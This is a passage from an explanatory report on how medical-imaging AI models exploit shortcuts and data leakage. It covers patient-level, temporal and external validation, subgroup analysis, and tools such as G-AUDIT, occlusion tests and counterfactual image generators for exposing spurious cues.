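| Astrocytoma or non-tumour tissue | 94.1% | 96.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Astrocytoma or oligodendroglioma | 88.6% | 83.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
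| Odd or even accession number | 80.8% | 78% | 82% of odd, 34% of even | 88% of odd, 6% of even |
| Same cases in both classes | 45.3% | 45.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

The platforms' own scores are precision and recall, which come out equal at the default threshold.

Images from the same patient explain the high score for a meaningless label. Each case had about ten images, all with the same accession number and therefore the same label. Google normally assigns 80% of images to training at random, so a test image would have about seven of the other nine images from its case in the training set. The chance that it had none is about one in two million. A model can therefore learn what each patient's tissue looks like, perhaps from the shade of the stain or the density of the cells, and give the label that patient had in training. This shortcut works as well on the test images as on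 the training images.

The shortcut stops working on new patients. When Jungo and Hewer submitted images from cases outside the training data, Google's model correctly classified 82% of those from odd-numbered cases but only 34% of those from even-numbered ones. Microsoft's model correctly classified 88% and 6%. If half of the new images were from odd-numbered cases, overall accuracy was 58% for Google's model and 47% for Microsoft's, which the pathologists regarded as pure chance. Both models tended to label images "odd", so someone who had checked only odd-numbered cases would have thought that the models worked.

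Another control supports this explanation. The pathologists divided the images of 67 cases between the two classes, about five from each case in each class, so recognising the patient no longer revealed the label. The reported scores fell to about 45%. The small difference from 50% could be luck, but the leakage could also produce it. If one of a case's ten images is in the test set, four of the remaining nine images have the same label and five have the other. A model that guessed in proportion to those labels would be right four times out of nine, or 44%.

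A negative control for this kind of leakage needs to give all of a patient's images the same meaningless label, as happens with accession numbers. Shuffling the diagnoses image by image would put most patients in both classes and produce a score of about 50% despite the leakage.

In a third control, the pathologists used the same 100 images in both classes but rotated those in one class by 180 degrees. Microsoft's platform reported 57.5%. Google's identified the rotated images as copies, so the experiment could not go ahead there, although the software did not detect ten different images of the same patient.

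These controls make one diagnostic result less impressive: telling apart astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas, two related brain tumours that a genetic test can distinguish. The platforms scored 88.6% and 83.5% on this task, not far above their scores for the meaningless label. When the pathologists left out cases originally diagnosed as a mixture of the two tumours, the scores rose to 90.9% and 88.5%, which suggests that the models did use the tumour's appearance. But without results on new cases, it is unclear how much of the score came from recognising patients.

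Code-free studies still use random splits. In October 2026, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues reported in *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* that a model on Google's Vertex AI had correctly classified all 200 test images of five rare brain diseases. The team had removed 12 exact duplicates from the public dataset, but this would not remove neighbouring slices of one patient's brain scan. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so the team could not prevent images of the same patient from being split between the training and test sets. The 95% interval for the accuracy, 98.2% to 100%, assumes that the 200 images are independent and would be too narrow if a few patients supplied most of them. Bachir and colleagues warn about both leakage and shortcuts, and do not present the result as evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

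Testing on randomly held-out images can show that a model has memorised individual images, but it cannot expose a cue shared by all the images from a patient, scanner or hospital, because the test set will contain the same cue.

### Whole patients

Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set prevents a model from scoring well by recognising patients. Jungo and Hewer did this with models that distinguish gliomas, which start in the brain, from metastases, which spread there from other organs. They retrained the models on 150 cases and tested them on 288 images from 28 others. The models classified 95% to 98% of each class correctly, which largely confirmed the platforms' own scores. Those scores had come from randomly chosen images, so leakage was possible here too, but it made little difference because the models had learned something that also distinguished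 the tumours of new patients.

The models could still have relied on a shortcut. Jungo and Hewer call the test external validation, but all the slides came from one laboratory and one scanner. If the laboratory had handled metastases differently from gliomas, the new cases would have shown the same difference. Jungo and Hewer acknowledge that the models might not transfer to other laboratories. The test also covered only 28 patients, so its 288 images provide less information than 288 independent cases would.

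The platforms' certainty scores were little help in finding mistakes. Wrong predictions had average scores between 78.5% and 91.6%, depending on the platform and the type of error, so a user who reviewed only low-certainty predictions would have missed many errors.

Other kinds of medical image have the same leakage problem. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* found that the training and test sets overlapped by 92% in one public version of a widely used collection of retinal scans. Models scored lower on a later version that had no overlap. *More slices, less truth* reports that published models for classifying magnetic resonance images usually exceed 95% accuracy when the test images are chosen at random, but reach only 60% to 90% when the test images come from separate patients. The studies had different tasks, so leakage may not explain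 the whole gap. In the paper's own experiments on heart scans, heat maps of the worst errors always highlighted structures around the heart instead of the heart. That would fit a model that recognises patients by their surrounding anatomy.

Keeping each patient's images in either the training set or the test set takes no programming, but someone has to know which images belong to the same patient. A public malaria dataset has 27,558 pictures of blood cells from about 200 patient slides. Every file name identifies the slide, yet *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split the pictures at random, as the first version of that study did. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, could confirm that patients had been kept separate in only four of 16 publications.

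Specialists who prepare their own images should find this easier because they have the patient records, but the platforms can make it harder. Jungo and Hewer had difficulty tracing misclassified images to their cases because neither platform displayed file names. They also found that using the same number of images from more cases did not improve the platforms' scores. They think this was because the training and test images came from the same cases. A user guided by those scores would see no reason to recruit more patients, even though a more varied group would probably improve the model's performance on new patients.

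### Later periods

A specialist with data from only one hospital can train a model on patients from earlier years and test it on patients from later years. This resembles real use, since a deployed model is applied to patients who came after those in its training data. The test can expose a model that relies on equipment or habits that have since changed, such as an old scanner, a particular stain or the wording of a report template. It can also expose a model that learned to tell years apart because most of the healthy patients in its training data came from one period and most of the sick ones from another. To detect this, the later test set must include healthy and sick patients from the same period.

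A test set from a later period cannot expose a cue that has stayed the same, such as the use of drains to treat collapsed lungs. Some patients return for follow-up and appear in both periods, so the developer still has to remove anyone from the test set who was in the training data.

Jungo and Hewer had slides spanning two decades, which would have allowed a test with data split by time, but they do not report one. Such tests seem rare elsewhere too. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reviewed 53 studies, and only one (1.9%) split its data by time during development.

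Data collected after a hospital starts using a model are harder to interpret. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die, and doctors respond with a treatment that saves her. The prediction will then look wrong in the records. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) recommends stating in advance how a validation study will handle such treatment decisions.

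### Other hospitals and devices

External validation can expose a model that relies on the signature of a particular hospital or machine, as it did for Zech's pneumonia model.

A specialist who already has data from several hospitals can run such a test without finding a new partner. She leaves out one hospital, trains on the others, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. Alpers and Westphal use the term internal-external validation for studies that imitate an external test with existing data. They demonstrate their approach on an international stroke trial from the 1990s by predicting deaths within 14 days in a country left out of the training data. For diagnosis, each hospital left out needs both sick and healthy patients. If all its patients were sick, the test could not distinguish a model that recognised the disease from one that gave every patient from an unfamiliar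 hospital a high score.

External validation can miss a shortcut if the outside hospital's data contain the same cue. In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. If dermatologists elsewhere also measure the moles that worry them, a model that detects rulers will do well there too. The FDA warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data.

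External datasets are often not fully independent of the training data. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found external validation in 75.8% of the studies it reviewed, but many of those studies used data from institutions in similar places or data prepared in similar ways. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the training benchmark, and few used data from independent hospitals. Developers can also choose an external dataset that happens to resemble their own, so Thirunavukarasu and colleagues advise reporting results on as many public datasets as possible.

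A lower score on outside data also does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. The review suggests that patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical routines may have differed between hospitals. Any of these differences could lower the score of a model that had learned only medically relevant features. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of externally validated deep-learning studies in which almost a quarter reported a fall of more than 0.10, but that figure does not show how many of the models had learned a shortcut.

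A second model can help explain why accuracy falls on held-out data. The COVIDx model that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on outside X-rays, but their Henry Ford model held up on the same images, so the images were not simply too difficult. The COVIDx model most likely failed because of what it had learned. A specialist with only one model cannot make this comparison, but she can check which patients it gets wrong. A shortcut is much more likely if the errors are concentrated among patients for whom a suspected cue gives the wrong answer than if they are spread evenly.

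### Cases in which the cue and the label disagree

She can also deliberately collect data from those patients. Jungo and Hewer trained a model on a small number of images of healthy lung and liver, and it appeared to tell the two organs apart accurately. But it classified a small piece of liver on an empty background as lung. Lung is full of air spaces, so it usually covers less of an image than solid liver. The pathologists suspected that the model was just responding to how much of the image contained tissue.

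They then added a few training images of small pieces of liver next to empty space, and the model stopped making this mistake. A pathologist can understand this kind of error immediately and correct it without programming. The paper gives no counts, so we don't know how many images this took or how thoroughly the pathologists tested the result. The new images weakened the correlation between tissue area and organ, but the model could still have used another cue, such as colour.

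To collect cases that expose a shortcut, a specialist needs to have a particular cue in mind. If the cue is visible, she can search the archive for sick patients without it and healthy patients with it. She can sometimes do the same for a cue she can't see, if the hospital records it. For example, if one scanner took most of the images of sick patients, she can look for healthy patients scanned on that machine and sick patients scanned on others. These cases would expose a model that relies on traces the scanner leaves in its images, even if nobody knows what those traces look like. The test will miss a cue that nobody has thought of or recorded, unless the selected cases happen to separate that cue from the disease too.

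These cases are usually rare, since the cue would not predict the label well if exceptions were common. Suppose a model detects the disease in 32 of 40 patients who lack the cue, a sensitivity of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 0.063. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 68% to 92%. The Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 65% to 90%, so the model could be missing anywhere from 10% to 35% of these patients.

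Reducing the margin to five points would take about 246 such patients. In the invented chest-drain example, where 4% of the images showed an untreated collapsed lung, a random test set would need more than 6,000 images to include that many, so searching the archive for them is far more efficient than enlarging the test set. The calculation assumes one image per patient. Forty images from four patients provide little more information about new patients than four images would.

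A small group can still expose a model that relies entirely on the cue. If the model misses all ten patients who lack the cue, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in such patients runs from 0% to 31%, which rules out the 80% suggested by its overall score. Partial reliance is much harder to establish. If sensitivity is 80% in 160 patients with the cue and 65% in 40 patients without it, the difference is 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31. A specialist could not tell from this result whether the difference came from a shortcut or from chance.

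### What an overall score can hide

A subgroup's score can be low even when the overall score is high. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), Walston, Takita and colleagues calculate the lowest possible sensitivity for a subgroup as 1 − (1 − S)/x, where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the patients. This minimum occurs when every patient the model misses belongs to the subgroup.

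In the studies covered by one review, a commercial chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, without changing the overall figure. This is a lower limit, and the review does not suggest that the product performs this badly. A subgroup that makes up 14% of patients could have a sensitivity of zero even if the overall figure were 86%.

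Strictly, x should be the subgroup's share of the patients who have the disease, since sensitivity is calculated only from those patients. In the chest-drain example, x is 20% for untreated patients, so a model could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 80%.

Few studies report enough to rule out such gaps. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies validating commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the size of at least one age, sex or ethnic subgroup and the product's performance in it. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance, and manufacturer sponsorship had no clear effect.

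Many of the studies that could be analysed by subgroup may be too small. Walston and colleagues estimated that a study of tuberculosis detection needs 139 patients of each sex with the disease to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points for each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 people in total, but one study with that prevalence had only 1,232. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may have been too small.

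The review counted only demographic groups. Subgroups defined by a chest drain or surgical ink are probably harder to analyse. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but someone usually has to label drains and ink by hand.

### How often developers use stronger tests

External validation is becoming more common but is still far from standard. Alpers and Westphal searched the titles and abstracts of papers on clinical prediction models and found that the share describing external validation rose from one of 33 (3.0%) in 2001 to 604 of 4,354 (13.9%) in 2025. A keyword search misses tests that appear only in the full text and counts some that never took place. When they read 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to include external validation, they found that 17 only discussed it as future work and another 23 described its purpose vaguely.

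Rates of external validation differ widely between fields. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found it in two of 61 studies. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (Arun, Grosheva and colleagues, 2025) found it in about 10% of 239 papers on models that diagnose lung cancer from tissue slides. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* found it in 24% of 1,263 studies, with the yearly number rising from 58 in 2021 to 93 in 2023. The reviews used different definitions and selection rules, so these rates are not strictly comparable. They also cover published models generally and do not show whether domain experts validate their models more or less often than engineers.

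Test data described as external sometimes are not. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI for antibiotic resistance, found that 45% of studies had an external evaluation, and most of these used data from another institution or a separately assembled dataset. But 8.8% of the studies misused the term "external validation" or "independent". The review suggests that journal reviewers ask which population the test data came from, and when and where they were collected. A doctor could ask the same questions about any model, including her own, without knowing how it works.

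Many studies provide less than reporting guidelines and regulators recommend. Under CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, authors should state whether their training and test sets are separate at the level of images, patients or institutions. Such standards are voluntary, and average compliance with CLAIM is 63%, according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for companies that want to market AI-enabled devices recommends keeping test data away from the developers, generally taking them from sites that did not supply development data, and analysing results by subgroup. It says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on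 AI, surgical robots next year*. Only half of the AI-enabled devices the agency had approved had a reported clinical performance study at the time of approval, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. A specialist who builds a model for her own hospital may not be preparing a marketing submission. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

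## Which tests expose a shortcut without new patients?

A specialist can still test the images and model she already has if she cannot find enough patients without the suspected cue or another hospital willing to share data. She can run the easiest tests with only a spreadsheet, before training anything. Others involve covering or editing images, and the most demanding need an engineer to retrain the model or build an image generator.

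### Predicting the label without the image

The easiest test does not use the images. The specialist lists each patient's diagnosis beside the hospital's records about the image, such as the scanner, department and date, and checks how well these records alone predict the diagnosis. A table showing the share of sick patients for each scanner is a good start. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises similar comparisons. Its example is that the choice of slide scanner should not depend on the patient's age, although the mix of diagnoses may.

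For a yes-or-no attribute, the AUROC of a rule that uses only that attribute is the average of the rule's sensitivity and specificity. In the invented chest-drain example, the rule "drain means collapsed lung" has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its AUROC is 0.875. If an image model trained on the same archive scores 0.87, that is no evidence that it has learned anything about lungs. Attributes in real records can be just as predictive. Zech's team reached an AUROC of 0.861 using only the hospital as a predictor, and in Badgeley's hip study, data about the hospital process predicted fractures better than the X-rays did.

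A high score shows that the data contain a correlation a model could exploit. That correlation may still be medically valid, as it is between age and many diseases, and the attribute may leave no trace in the image. A low score rules out only the attributes in the spreadsheet. Attributes with many values, such as the exact date, can also seem predictive by chance, so the specialist should work out the rule on one group of patients and score it on another.

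### Ranking recorded attributes with G-AUDIT

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extend this check by also testing whether the image contains information about the attribute. Their method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA and appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. It scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much information the attribute carries about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

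Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, or H(Y) − H(Y|A). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the invented example, 20% of patients have a collapsed lung, which gives an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Among patients with a drain, 80% have a collapsed lung, which also gives 0.72 bits. Among those without a drain, 5% have a collapsed lung, which gives 0.29 bits. A fifth of the patients have a drain, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.29, or about 0.37 bits. The drain's utility is about 0.35 bits, nearly half of the original uncertainty. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories, so its published scores are not directly comparable with this figure.

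To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a second network to predict the attribute from the image. It repeats the training with different images held out until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. It then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

The disease can distort this score. If one scanner handled most of the sick patients, a network could identify the scanner by recognising the disease, without detecting any effect of the scanner on the image. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each diagnosis when the disease causes what the image shows. It does not do this when the label is a consequence of the data, because separating patients by outcome can create a false association. Suppose injuries and infections both kill patients but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without an injury are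 more likely to have had an infection, so the two seem related.

Drenkow's team first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the diagnoses grouped into malignant and benign.

| Recorded attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
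| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The team had resized every picture to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a network could still recover the original size. Few people would suspect image height of causing bias, and someone who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three highest-ranked attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins explains that if a cancer clinic and a general clinic use different cameras, a model can associate one camera with cancer, which is useless when a patient takes a photograph with a smartphone.

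To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect a model's performance, the researchers added an artificial, easily detectable mark to the images and varied its correlation with the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version, then tested it on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the year and image size, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the trace a camera leaves is harder to detect than a deliberate mark, and its correlation with the diagnosis would rarely reverse completely at another hospital.

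The second dataset had 5,201 short passages from medical records, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

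The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive-care records for predicting death. Here the attributes were inputs to the model, so many were easy to detect. They included missing values, such as a placeholder where a temperature should have been. A missing measurement may reflect how staff treated a patient more than the patient's condition. Some attributes could also have lowered AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

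G-AUDIT, the method from Drenkow and colleagues, can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. They write that it would automatically detect cues such as chest drains, which researchers had found by inspecting images, but this is true only if someone has recorded which images show a drain, as Oakden-Rayner did by eye. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it could miss two that reveal the diagnosis only in combination. A high ranking does not show that any particular model uses the attribute, and a doctor still has to decide whether using it would be medically reasonable.

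Running G-AUDIT requires code, but a specialist can approximate the detectability test on a code-free platform. She uploads the same images labelled by scanner instead of by diagnosis, keeps each patient's images in the same set, and includes only healthy patients so that the model cannot use signs of disease to identify the scanner. A high score on patients held out of training means that the model can identify the scanner from the images. If a table also showed that sick patients came mostly from one scanner, she would have good reason to collect different data before training the diagnostic model.

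### Looking for cues that nobody recorded

Software can also suggest attributes that are missing from the records. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them. Each number tends to represent one property, such as brightness or position. The method ranks the numbers by how much they differ between labels, then changes one number at a time and shows the rebuilt pictures. A person judges what is changing and whether it matters for the task.

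In X-rays from the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave's team had studied, the number that differed most between the labels represented the patient's position. Infected patients appeared closer to the scanner. In photographs of lemons sorted by quality, a number representing zoom level ranked highly because the bad lemons tended to be close-ups. The team says nobody had noticed the zoom cue before. Across six datasets, a person had to look at no more than three numbers to find a cue.

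The method suits specialists, who would judge pictures instead of statistics. However, the researchers already knew most of the cues they were looking for and did not test the method with other users. Changing the number for position also altered the appearance of the lungs, which a doctor might have mistaken for signs of disease. The images were only 128 pixels on each side, too small to show many fine details. Like G-AUDIT, the method examines the data and does not show whether a given diagnostic model uses the cue.

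In *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, Kim and colleagues used a foundation model trained on medical images and text to audit datasets for named concepts. Such a model could in principle score every X-ray for "chest drain" without anyone labelling the images by hand. The user would still have to think of the concept or choose it from a list.

### Covering the relevant part of the image

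A specialist can test for a cue outside the diseased area by covering the part of the image that should matter and checking whether accuracy drops. In *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni (2021) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what remained. These networks did about as well as those trained on whole images, so test scores on such datasets were not evidence that a model could recognise the disease.

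That experiment retrained the networks, so it tested the data. It proved that the edges of the images were enough to predict the label, but a model trained on whole images might still use the lungs. To test a finished model, the specialist covers the same area in the test images with an ordinary image editor and submits them, without retraining, to a platform that returns predictions. If the model still gets most answers right, it must be using something outside the covered area.

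If accuracy falls to chance when the relevant part of the image is covered, the model may still be using a shortcut. Covering the lung also hides a chest drain that lies over it, and some of the scanner's noise, which is present throughout the image. The model may also fail because it has never seen an image with a black rectangle. Covering an irrelevant area of the same size in another set of copies shows how much the rectangle itself disrupts the model.

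The test should use the same rectangular cover for every image, because a patch cut to the outline of each mole would reveal the mole's size and border, which help doctors diagnose melanoma. The specialist also has to know where signs of the disease can appear. Heart failure, for example, can enlarge the heart as well as affect the lungs, so a model that still detects it with the lungs covered may be working properly.

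For models that answer written questions about images, the equivalent is to remove the image altogether, as Gu's team did with general-purpose models.

Software can search automatically for the part of an image that a model relies on. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called ReX, which divides an image into four parts, covers them in different combinations and records which combinations preserve the model's answer. ReX then subdivides the important parts and repeats the process. The result approximates the smallest set of pixels that produces the same answer when everything else is covered. If those pixels lie outside the brain in a scan that the model labels "tumour", the specialist has a specific reason to distrust the model.

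The search is less informative when the answer is "no tumour", because there is no tumour to locate. Like a heat map, it also cannot mark a drain that is absent.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

The tests of the data do not show whether a diagnostic model uses an attribute that the image reveals. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by training networks to predict both a disease and an attribute such as age from the same internal features. Strengthening the training signal for age made the features represent age more clearly, and reversing the signal made them represent it less clearly.

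This produces a series of models that encode different amounts of information about age. For each one, the researchers measure how well age can be recovered from the features and how much the model's performance differs between age groups. If the performance gap grows and shrinks with the amount of age information, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause, such as the disease being harder to see in older patients. Brown's team found some gaps that shortcuts did not explain.

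The test needs an engineer to add a second output to the network, change how the training signal passes through it, and train the model many times. A platform that only accepts images and returns predictions does not allow this. The test also needs a recorded attribute, so it cannot discover a cue that nobody suspects. *RoentMod* adds that such tests can identify shortcuts but do not measure how much a shortcut affects performance or remove the shortcut during training. Domain experts contribute by choosing the attributes worth testing.

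### Editing one feature

Counterfactual images test a finished model more directly. Winkler's team made theirs with only a surgical marker and a camera, and DeGrave's team edited X-rays by hand. Image generators, however, can change features that a person could not easily paint in or erase.

*RoentMod* adds a disease to a real chest X-ray in response to a written request. It combines two existing models, one that generates chest X-rays and one that modifies pictures, without training either further. It is free and takes under 2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, or under 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. A specialist would need help installing it, but could write the requests herself if she worded them precisely.

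The researchers used it to test four existing models that each look for many diseases. They took X-rays in which radiologists had reported nothing abnormal and made six copies of each, adding a different disease to each copy. A model that recognised each disease independently would raise its score only for the disease in the picture. All four models also changed their scores for diseases the researchers had not tried to add. In ElixrB, a foundation model, the pneumonia and pulmonary-oedema scores were especially sensitive and rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another foundation model, Ark+, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points.

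The team interprets this as a tendency to give sicker patients higher scores for everything. Some of these links make medical sense, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer. They would still count as shortcuts if a doctor expected each score to reflect what is visible in the image.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested a shortcut they had created. X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, usually with the patient standing, look different from those taken from front to back, often with the patient in bed. The team selected training images so that the view became an increasingly good predictor of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. At the strongest setting, 81% of the back-to-front images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back images.

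The researchers trained models at ten strengths of this correlation, then used their generator, RadCF, to change the view in each test image. The edit changed the diagnosis in 11% of images with the weakest correlation and 47% with the strongest. Ordinary changes, such as flipping the image or adjusting its colours, had a small, steady effect, so the models were not just becoming more sensitive to edits in general.

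AUROC on unedited X-rays was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models. It tended to fall as the shortcut became stronger, but a developer with a single model would not know that a score of 0.75 was lower than it should have been. Given the 11% figure, a specialist who sees the diagnosis change in one image out of ten cannot conclude much without knowing how often it would change in a model that does not use the cue.

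In a second experiment, the team added edited images to the training data so that each view appeared with and without fluid. Under the strongest correlation, the share of changed diagnoses fell from 59% to 12%. The researchers generated the training and test images with different versions of RadCF, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to handle one generator's edits.

### Edits that change more than intended

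If anything else important changed along with the cue, these experiments don't prove that the model uses the cue. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 of *RoentMod*'s images without knowing what the researchers had requested. They judged 93% of the images realistic, and the six diseases used in the experiment appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have shown them. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images that should have gained only pulmonary oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images made for each of the other diseases.

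When someone asks the generator for pneumonia and the model's heart score rises, the generator may really have added an enlarged heart. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it does not explain every result, because the scores for many other diseases also rose. The readers did not rate any real X-rays for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that generated images may contain changes that a model can detect but people cannot see.

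RadCF has a similar problem. After it changed the view, a separate classifier recognised the original effusion status in only about 73% of images, compared with 83% after an edit to the patient's age. The classifier makes mistakes, but some edits may also have added or removed fluid, and in those images the diagnosis should have changed. The steady increase from 11% to 47% is more convincing than either percentage alone, because the same generator edited the images for every model.

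Removing a medical device, the edit most relevant to the drain example, was harder. On Brazilian chest X-rays, edits to add or remove devices succeeded about 73% of the time, as measured by a classifier. If a failed edit leaves the drain visible, the model's answer will stay the same and the model will seem not to depend on the drain. A radiologist can catch many of these failures by looking at the edited images before counting the predictions. She can also use the generator to reproduce an image with no edit. If the model's answer still changes, the generator caused the change.

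Kelly and colleagues object to generators more fundamentally, because a generator explains one opaque model with another. Their method works without a generator. It starts with an image that the model classifies as healthy and finds a similar one that the model classifies as diseased. ReX identifies the pixels that mattered most in the second image. The method then moves the pixel values in a small area of the first image towards the values of those pixels until the classification changes. The team tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those made by generators.

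A doctor can choose which area to change, and the same edit gives the same result every time. The edited patch may look nothing like a real tumour, which Kelly's team considers acceptable because the aim is to learn what the model responds to. But a method that keeps adjusting pixels until the answer changes may find a weakness that ordinary images never trigger. If such an edit outside the lesion changes the answer from "healthy" to "diseased", the model is fragile there, but this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the same change caused by adding an ordinary ruler or ink mark.

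### Can people name the cue from edited images?

RoentMod and RadCF require the user to choose what to change in the image. Other methods start with an answer different from the model's original one and alter the image until the model gives that answer. The user then looks at what changed, so she doesn't need to suspect the cue in advance.

The classifier has to guide such an edit. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (*GANterfactual*, 2022) point out that a generator trained only to turn healthy X-rays into sick ones would show how the two groups differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences. They therefore penalise their generator when the classifier does not label the edited X-ray as intended. In their study, people without medical expertise understood a pneumonia model better with these images than with two kinds of heat map, and trusted it more. The study did not ask participants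 to identify a shortcut, and greater trust would be harmful if the model used one.

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people which image features a model used. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees through an online platform and analysed 192 valid responses. The images showed two kinds of invented animal made of blocks, which differed in whether their legs pointed inwards or outwards. The model mainly used the legs, but also the animals' colour and, to a lesser degree, the shape of the blocks. It did not consistently use the background or the animals' posture.

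Each participant saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. The second showed counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the model gave the other answer. The third highlighted image regions belonging to concepts found by software. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model.

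| Attribute | Correct with image grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts misled people. They highlighted areas of the image, which can't distinguish an animal's colour, shape and legs because all three occupy the same area. In Adebayo's experiment, concept scores worked best, probably because the charts named the cue in words.

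Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped more people notice the colour cue, which was the hardest to find in the grid. They also led more people to wrongly suspect the background. The edits changed the background very slightly, by about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this concluded that the background mattered. A radiologist looking at generated X-rays could make the same mistake and reject a sound model because of a change the generator introduced.

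The grid is the easiest of the three displays to reproduce, because anyone whose platform returns a score for each image can sort the test images by score and look at them side by side. A radiologist might then notice that drains are common at one end and rare at the other. Participants who expected a rule without exceptions tended to miss the colour cue, because they saw both animals in both colours and decided that colour was irrelevant. Those who thought in terms of tendencies did better. Similarly, a few drain-free X-rays among the high scores would not rule out a drain shortcut.

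The participants learned all they needed to know about the animals in a few minutes, so the study does not show how medical knowledge would help or interfere. The researchers also chose not to ask them whether the model was fit for use. In pilot studies, people had called a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased.

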